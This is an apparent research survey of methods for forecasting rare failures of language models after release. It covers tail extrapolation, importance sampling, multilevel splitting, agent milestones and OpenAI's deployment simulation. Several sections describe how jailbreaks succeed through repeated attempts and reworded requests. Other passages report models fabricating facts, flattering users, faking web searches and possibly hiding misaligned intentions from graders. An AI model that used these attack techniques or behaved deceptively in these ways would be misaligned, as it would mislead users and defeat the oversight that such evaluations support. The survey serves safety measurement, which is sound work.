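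They also explain why the method tends to over-predict. It treats the top score in a test of 1,000 queries as a one-in-a-thousand event, but the score's true rarity varies from test to test and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that. This error makes the forecast probability rise too fast as n grows. With ten points and a 100-fold extrapolation, the average forecast is right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the intended one. At 1,000-fold, it is right for one nearly ten times larger. Jones and colleagues noticed in their red-teaming experiments that the forecasts were slightly too high, and more so over longer extrapolations. A different convention for assigning rarities removes the bias but leaves most of the scatter. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a forecast is well determined or accurate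 only by luck.

All this matters more the further a forecast extrapolates. The experiments stopped at about three orders of magnitude because generating a realistic deployment of millions of queries was too expensive. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating over six, and nobody has checked a forecast at that distance. An error in the slope throws the forecast off further with each additional factor of ten, even though, as Jones and colleagues argue, the longer distance is only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot.

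### Whether queries are independent

The method treats test and deployment queries as independent draws from one unchanging population. The population can shift after release, but independence can fail even if it doesn't. *WildChat* reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in its logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online. If 10,000 people send the same prompt, that is in effect one draw, not the 10,000 that the forecast assumes, so the riskiest query tends to be less extreme than forecast. But people presumably pass on the prompts that work. A shared prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% would cause about 100 failures in 10,000 uses, and the test may have missed it.

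A user who meets a refusal can also rephrase the question. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. The probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one question, about making a person feel inferior, Microsoft's Phi-4 went from about five in a trillion on the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 on the most effective paraphrase. Someone who keeps rewording a request is looking for a wording that works, so a few of their attempts can be as likely to produce a harmful answer as a great many random queries. Jones and colleagues limit their claims to adversaries who do not adapt in this way.

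### Repeated attempts at the same request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured how an attacker's success rate grows with repeated attempts. The attacker sends altered versions of a harmful request until the model complies. Across a set of requests, the success rate within N attempts roughly followed another power law, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b). A curve fitted to a tenth of the samples could be used to forecast the success rate for the full number. For some models, including GPT-4o, success seemed to grow faster than the power law predicts.

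Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this law is odd, because the failure rate for a single request should fall much faster than a power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. They confirmed that individual requests behave this way. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some requests have extremely small success probabilities and still fail after a great many attempts.

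For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is exactly 1/(k + 1). About 1% of requests are therefore still unbroken after 100 attempts, whereas a request with a success probability p of 0.5 per attempt would almost certainly be broken within 20. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only when the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). This explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data. Attackers had broken every request against it within the sampling budget, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the curve, and success rose faster than any power law.

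These results provide little support for the Gumbel-tail method, although both involve power laws and rare failures. The repeated-attempts curve depends on the most resistant requests, whereas the Gumbel-tail forecast depends on the least resistant, so a good fit at one end of the distribution is little evidence of a good fit at the other.

The statistical lessons from pass@k forecasting do carry over. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms and extending it. Ordinary least squares treats the points as independent and equally noisy, but they come from the same samples and some are much noisier than others. A power law may also hold only at large k, in which case a line fitted at small k reflects a term that becomes negligible as k grows. The Gumbel-tail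 fit has the same weaknesses. Its ten points are the ranked results of one sample, and the highest is the noisiest.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the whole distribution of success probabilities. They assume it is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each problem. They also spend more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems. With 10,000 samples in total, their predictions came much closer than the straight-line fits to results measured with 10,000 samples per problem. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies a similar beta model to jailbreaks. Kazdan and colleagues' method requires attempts to be independent, with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from refusals.

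Researchers disagree even about the shape of the repeated-attempts curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that success grows polynomially with the number of attempts under ordinary conditions and exponentially when the attacker adds an optimised jailbreak. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and argues that the apparent switch to exponential growth is caused by small datasets. That is plausible, because any finite set of requests has a hardest one, and after enough attempts it dominates the average failure rate, which must then fall exponentially. The curve can therefore change shape because of the benchmark as well as the model.

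### Measuring the right probability

For most of Anthropic's misuse results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, instead of sampling answers and grading them. This shortcut takes a single pass through the model. To measure behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so the probability of the fixed sentence may be far below the probability of a useful answer. The key-word measure is higher, but it applies only to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

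A smaller check used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as dangerous if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest. When a deployment query had more than a 50% chance of producing a dangerous answer but no test query did, 75% of forecasts predicted this. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but the check could cover only fairly common failures. With 100 samples per query (500 for a few topics), a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always show no failures. Errors measured in orders of magnitude also can't be large when the true probabilities are close to 1.

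Instead of using a fixed sentence, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a grader would mark a response as harmful. They estimated this risk on 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70%, which served as the deployment set. But the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both, so the experiment tested how well they could measure risk more than how well they could extrapolate it.

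Outside researchers have not repeated the misuse experiments. Schwarzer and Niekum used their password game instead because a replication would mean releasing potentially dangerous material. The models in Anthropic's tests all date from 2024. The single-pass shortcut suits them better than models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning differs on every run and affects the probability of the final answer. Testers have to sample responses from reasoning models instead. If even the riskiest test queries fail only once in a million attempts, finding ten failures for each of ten queries would take about 100 million responses, so the method works for very rare behaviour only if testers can measure elicitation probabilities with less computation.

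## Sampling methods that measure very small probabilities

Statisticians have two standard techniques for estimating the probability of events too rare to count directly, and researchers have recently adapted both to language models. In importance sampling, the tester samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects the estimate for the difference. In multilevel splitting, the tester breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps. Either technique could supply the elicitation probabilities that tail extrapolation starts from, using a fraction of the compute that repeated sampling needs.

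### Importance sampling

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model, the target, gives a harmful answer to one particular query. The tester samples answers from a substitute model that gives harmful answers often. Each answer x then counts for

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the target writes exactly that answer and q(x) is the probability that the substitute does. The tester can calculate both, because a model's probability of writing a text is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. The estimate from k answers is

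(1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ),

where h(x) is 1 if the grader marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The substitute writes some answers too often, and the weights shrink those answers' contributions by the same factor, so the estimate is right on average.

For example, suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the substitute gives one half the time. If the substitute makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, each has a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the substitute contains about 500 harmful ones, so the estimate is 500 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 3% of that value. The tester would need 10 million answers from the target itself to get the same precision.

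Real substitutes save much less, because they make some harmful answers much more likely and others barely more likely. The weights then vary, and a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that small differences between the two models also build up over a long answer. If their probabilities differed by 5% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight would change by a factor of about 17,000 after 200 tokens. The differences partly cancel in practice, but long answers still tend to have less stable weights than short ones.

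### Covering every way to fail

The estimate is right on average only if the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the target can. For the estimate to be accurate with a realistic sample size, the substitute must also produce each important kind of harmful answer fairly often.

Suppose that 80% of the target's harmful answers begin with a refusal and then give the information anyway, while the other 20% comply at once. A substitute that hardly ever refuses might comply at once half the time but write a refusal followed by the information only once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers from the substitute would have a 90% chance of containing none of the refusal-first harmful answers, and the estimate would be about one in 50,000, five times too low. Most of the remaining samples would contain one such answer, with a weight of 0.8, which would raise the estimate to about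 one in 1,200, eight times too high. The average over many samples would still be correct, but a tester normally has only one sample.

The tester also gets no warning. The low sample contains about 500 harmful answers with similar weights, so the calculated standard error is about 3%, as it was with the good substitute.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using a small model that writes children's stories. They tuned two substitute-based methods, including the one by Angell and colleagues, to find stories that scored at least 5 on a toxicity classifier. Both estimates came within 8% of the true rate, about four in 100,000. Liu and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 3, which made the event more than six times as common, and reused the same samples. This time the estimates were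 about 60% too low. Testers can tune a new substitute when they widen the definition of harm on purpose, but they won't know they need one if they have overlooked a way for the model to fail.

### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of the target model as the substitute. A variant that is only slightly less safe yields few harmful answers, while the answers of a much less safe one no longer resemble the target's, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore created a range of variants and used a tenth of the queries to select the one that should give the steadiest estimates. Blending some of the target's token probabilities into a variant also ensures that it can produce anything the target can, although perhaps very rarely.

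The test covered the 313 harmful requests from the first section. Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 attempts per request. For each request, the test compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two generally agreed for all five models. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 weighted answers were enough, whereas 500 ordinary answers would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

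The method also worked for faults that users don't ask for. With 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait, Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models flattered the user or made things up. They needed about 5% of the samples that direct counting would need. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

These checks only cover probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts and so gave no count to compare with. Nobody has confirmed their smallest estimates, such as the five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one wording of a question about making someone feel inferior. For that wording, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, yet one harmless rewording had an estimated 14% chance of a harmful answer. A zero presumably means that the substitute's sample contained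 no harmful answer, but the target might still give one. There is better evidence for the high estimates, because harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts when the researchers sampled directly from the target on the rewordings with the highest estimates.

Measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each request can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

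The estimates also give a forecast for queries outside the test. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of test queries have at least a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will have a chance that high. The successful forecast for unseen paraphrases described in the previous section used this formula. But when no test query exceeds τ, the observed share gives F(τ) = 1, so the forecast risk is zero for a deployment of any size. To forecast probabilities higher than that of the riskiest test query, a tester has to extrapolate the tail of the distribution.

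A 20-fold reduction is also too small for the rarest failures. The previous section's example, with ten queries that each fail once in a million attempts, would still need five million responses instead of 100 million. In principle, importance sampling reduces the number of responses by a larger factor as the event becomes rarer, but a good substitute also becomes harder to build. Yang and colleagues observe that Angell's method uses harmful answers to construct and tune the variant, and that collecting them can itself be a rare-event problem.

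Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, guided by a signal that changes smoothly as the copy gets closer to producing it. When a few answers start to dominate the weights, a penalty pulls the copy back towards the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For a group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training the copy. On the smaller model, with only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

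That margin is wide, but direct sampling with thousands of answers would give no information about such events. However, the 800-fold figure comes from events such as the presence of particular tokens, which a program can check without error. It is much harder to build a smooth and accurate measure of whether an answer helps someone make a weapon.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting starts with a score S that measures how close a sample is to failing. If failure means reaching a score of τ, the tester sets intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = τ. The failure probability is then

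P(S ≥ τ) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ τ | S ≥ L_{K−1}).

A tester can split a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The tester draws 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 that score highest, copies them to make 1,000 again, and alters the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the lowest score kept. After six rounds, some samples have reached the failure region. If the altered copies were fully independent, the final estimate would have a typical error of 23%, and direct sampling would need more than 18 million draws to match it. The copies are never fully independent, and altering them takes extra computation, so the real saving is smaller.

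The method depends on a score with intermediate levels, which a yes-or-no grader doesn't provide. Ideally, the score of a half-written answer would be the probability that it will end in failure. But Yang and colleagues note that, before the model has written anything, this probability is the number the tester is trying to find.

Liu and colleagues propose Weighted Ensemble, a related splitting method from physics, where researchers have used it since the 1990s to simulate rare events such as proteins binding to each other. The target model starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, the program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem likely to end in harm. The program replaces them with 500 copies that share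 their combined probability of 1%, so each copy that ends in a harmful answer adds 0.002% to the estimate.

Every word comes from the target model, so the method does not rely on a substitute that could miss a way of failing. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the answers, but bad grouping makes it noisier and can waste most of the computation. On one story prompt with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the method with the best grouping needed half as many samples as direct sampling would. That grouping sorted answers by the model's internal activity early on and by their toxicity scores later. Grouping by toxicity scores alone required more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, and random grouping required more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from 40 runs had a standard deviation 1.6 times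 the true probability.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The table below gives the error of the average over five runs. The last column gives the calculated typical error of direct sampling with the same total number of samples.

| Type of request | Failure rate | Angell's method | Weighted Ensemble | Direct sampling (typical) |
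|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% too low | 14% too low | 9% either way |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% too low | 16% too low | 7% either way |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% too high | 26% too high | 28% either way |

Weighted Ensemble did better than Angell's method in each case, but neither clearly beat direct sampling. These failures are common enough to count directly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on rare ones. The reference rates are also rough, because each comes from 10,000 samples, which for the illegal-goods request included only about 25 failures.

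### Random inputs and fixed outputs

Research on very small probabilities in language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, in which Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how likely a random input is to trigger a given output. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so only the inputs were random. The inputs were strings of random elements, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and the rare event was the model producing one particular token next.

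The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 model runs, so few that direct sampling would almost always have found nothing.

They tried two approaches. The first, importance sampling, favours inputs that push the model towards the target token, then corrects the estimate for this bias. The second, which they call activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from the model's internal state without finding any input that triggers the token. Their main version of it records the state just before the output for many random inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target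 token. With 65,536 recorded states, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which is an approximation.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling can count only the failures it finds. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No feasible search would find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaved only after seeing some obscure sign that it was in real use could be similarly hard to catch by search. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the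 model might see after release.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same models and target tokens. They sampled internal states and scored each one by how far the target token was ahead of or behind the strongest competing token. This avoids searching through text, where the importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. But the samples come from a distribution fitted to the model's real internal states, and a poor fit produced some severe underestimates. Some of the extreme samples may also be states that no input could produce.

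### When an underestimate costs more

To compare these methods, researchers need a way to score their errors. One option is the squared error of the logarithm, which treats an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high as equally bad. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

It is zero when the estimate is correct, and it rises much faster for underestimates:

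| Estimate | Squared log error (base 10) | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 3.6 |

The choice of loss can change which method scores best. If one method's estimates are ten times too low half the time and ten times too high the other half, and another's are always 20 times too high, the first method has the lower average squared log error, at 1 against 1.7. But the second does better on Itakura–Saito loss, averaging 2.0 against 4.1, because that loss penalises underestimates more heavily and the second method never underestimates.

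Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal in real estimates. They define a family of losses

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p,

where q is the true probability and p the estimate. (These letters meant something different in the formula for importance sampling.) The setting α controls the balance. With ε close to zero, α = 1.5 treats errors in both directions alike, higher values punish underestimates more, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

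At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while a developer worried about false alarms might prefer the less biased one.

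This doesn't give forecasters a reason to inflate their estimates, because all the losses in the family are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The chance that the next response fails is then about five in a million, and every loss in the family rewards that answer. Squared log error isn't proper, and it rewards an answer of one in a million. A developer who used it to choose between forecasters would encourage them to understate the risk.

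The scoring also explains why the two studies appear to disagree about importance sampling. Wu and Hilton ranked it first after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers don't know for a real model. They made the adjustment because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, so the zeros counted heavily against importance sampling. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

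### Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

Red-teamers also look for inputs that make a model fail, and Wu and Hilton based one of their importance-sampling methods on a well-known algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate the probability of failure if the tester can calculate how likely each input is under the query distribution and how likely the search was to produce it.

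This calculation is easy for their random strings, but nobody knows how likely a real user is to type a particular prompt. Suppose a search finds 1,000 prompts that always make a model fail. If users send each one once in a trillion messages, the prompts together cause one failure per billion messages. If users send just one of them once in a million messages, the failure rate is at least a thousand times higher. The number of prompts a search finds is therefore almost no guide to the failure rate.

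An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety. Developers often use adversarial training, which trains a model on the failures a search has found, but Wu and Hilton note that the resulting protection generally transfers poorly to failures found by other searches. They suggest training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure directly. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since it relies on the same examples. Training with an estimate based on the model's internal state could in principle also reduce failures that no search had found.

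Estimating these probabilities can also make the search for jailbreaks more efficient. Many jailbreak algorithms try a prompt once and move on if the model refuses. Angell and colleagues suggest that it may take less compute to sample the same prompt repeatedly, or to use estimated probabilities to decide which prompts to alter further.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent may have to complete many steps to do something seriously harmful, such as copying itself to a new server. It may finish the whole task so rarely that counting complete successes gives little information. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones. A tester starts the agent at the beginning of each milestone, with the earlier work already done, and multiplies the success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. If each of four milestones has a one-in-ten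 chance of success, the whole task has a one-in-10,000 chance, but the tester can measure each milestone with a few dozen runs.

This method is multilevel splitting with levels chosen by hand, and the choice can introduce errors. Højmark and colleagues examined the method later in 2024 and found that it underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks. One likely reason is that an agent can reach the goal by a route that skips some of the milestones.

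Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what the tester can conclude if the agent fails every milestone test. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a milestone on each attempt. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in ten billion. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is about four in a million, or 40,000 times higher.

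The same test results can therefore support very different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a tester wants to show with 97.5% confidence that an agent has at most a 1% chance of completing a task during deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that ten failed tests at each of four milestones are enough to cover 169 deployment attempts if every failure means starting again, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Real agents can often save files and carry on from where they stopped, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth. Covering ten times as many attempts requires about ten times as many failed tests if the agent keeps its progress, but only about 1.8 times as many if it always starts again.

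The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. The tests can't confirm this. Suppose an agent has the right idea in 1% of its runs, and passes every milestone in those runs and none in the others. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000. But the agent would pass both milestones in 1% of runs, which is 100 times as often.

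Averages over different tasks can mislead in a similar way. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%, which is not its rate on any of the tasks. If the dangerous task is among those the agent usually completes, the average understates its chance of completing that task by more than half.

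### How far the tests are from frontier practice

Researchers tested the methods for random inputs and harmful answers on models far smaller than frontier models. The studies of random inputs used models with at most four layers, and those of harmful answers used small open-weight chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B. One reason is that to check an estimate, researchers need the true probability, which takes a huge number of samples to find. Yang and colleagues say this limited the size of the models they could study. A developer who wanted to check a one-in-a-billion estimate for its own model would face the same difficulty.

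Nearly all the methods also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which most outside evaluators lack. Weighted Ensemble can run on harmfulness scores alone, usually with less accurate results, if the evaluator can pause an answer and continue it several times from the same point. A developer that makes a less safe variant of a frontier model must also keep it from being stolen or misused.

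The harmful-answer experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and longer conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer, so it is a product of many more terms and is likely to be less stable. For a conversation, the tester needs a simulated user that reacts to each answer, so the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how realistic the simulation is.

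Grading errors are a particular problem for importance sampling. In the first example, each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000, but an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 2, because the target refuses twice as often as the substitute. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal in the sample as harmful, that refusal counts as much as 10,000 harmful answers and makes the estimate about 21 times too high. A tester can catch this mistake by checking the answers with the largest weights. Harmful answers that the grader misses are harder to catch, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce them.

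Finally, the queries in these experiments were not typical of what users send. Angell and colleagues chose requests and leading questions that caused failures often enough to check the estimates. An ordinary prompt would usually have had a negligible chance of producing flattery or an invented fact. The researchers see estimating failure rates over realistic, harmless prompts as an important next step. This requires a good model of what users ask.

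## Replaying real conversations on an unreleased model

A company with a popular product can reuse real conversations with its current model instead of building a model of what users ask. In deployment simulation, the company removes the last reply from each conversation and has the unreleased model write a new one. The share of new replies that show an unwanted behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT conversations and published the results in June 2026. The method mainly supports premise 2, that the test matches the deployment, because real users wrote the inputs. It adds little to premise 1, because it estimates rates by counting, so it can measure only fairly common behaviours.

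Three of the researchers, Williams, Raymond and Carroll, had described an earlier version of the method in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. They reported two deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1: asking users for unnecessary confirmations, and using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, the earlier version could predict whether a behaviour's real rate was about to increase very significantly.

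### From old conversations to a checked forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix), and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
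4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and count the share of replies that the grader flags.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, because the user's later messages responded to the old model and may not fit what the new one wrote. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. A single reply could still miss problems that build up over a conversation, since the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, may be one such problem. The simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 32.1, but the researchers don't say why the forecast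 was too low.

### Conversations, behaviours and baselines

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The main accuracy results cover forecasts for the last three models. The forecast for GPT-5.4 started from GPT-5.2 conversations because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

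The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the researchers used them. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from other companies' software. The forecasts therefore describe only part of what OpenAI's models do. People with something to hide may also be more likely to use temporary chats.

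They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation. To detect deception, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning that model writes before answering. For example, a reply counts as containing fabricated facts if the tested model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Williams and colleagues warn that such graders could stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

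The forecast and the later measurement rely on the same graders, so close agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. If a grader missed half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast could match the measured rate and still be half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The test deliberately overrepresents failures, so its scores don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in real use. For each of the nine behaviours it covers, they therefore fitted a line relating the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. A line fitted to three points is a weak basis for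 a forecast, so the simulation should be able to beat it.

### How blind the forecasts were

Preregistering a forecast means recording it, along with the method for scoring it, before seeing the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. But their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which puts deployment on 5 March, the day before they registered the forecasts. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the window excluded the first week of use.

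After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They kept the same list of behaviours, scoring and statistical tests. The measurement window had already closed, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The main results use these new forecasts, which came too late to inform the release.

They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Correcting the first made the Challenging Prompts forecasts more accurate. The second was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the previous model's rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

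If the forecast rate is p and the grader later flags K of N real replies, the registered score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

This is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. The researchers averaged the difference between two methods' scores over all the behaviours. To test whether this average was significant, they reversed the signs of the individual differences in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the observed one. The table shows how many behaviours the simulation forecast better than each alternative, with the p-value for the average difference.

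| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised simulation, 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the mistakes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The original forecasts, the only ones made at the time of release, did not significantly beat either alternative. The final version narrowly beat Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. No version significantly beat the assumption that nothing will change.

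### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. It got the direction right for 12 of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues attribute this result to the GPT-5.4 study, but the figures combine all three releases. Only four of the 13 rates come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two.

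Three of the standard test's six misses were ties because none of the models produced any extremist content on Challenging Prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the standard test in 7. Failing to detect a rare behaviour is a weakness of the standard test, but ten cases are too few to show that the simulation is better on the other behaviours.

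For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the standard test in 9, so neither did much better than chance. Some of those small changes may be noise, which no method could predict. When the researchers included the behaviours that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

### Predicting the rate

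Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

These figures are less impressive than they look because some behaviours are consistently more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

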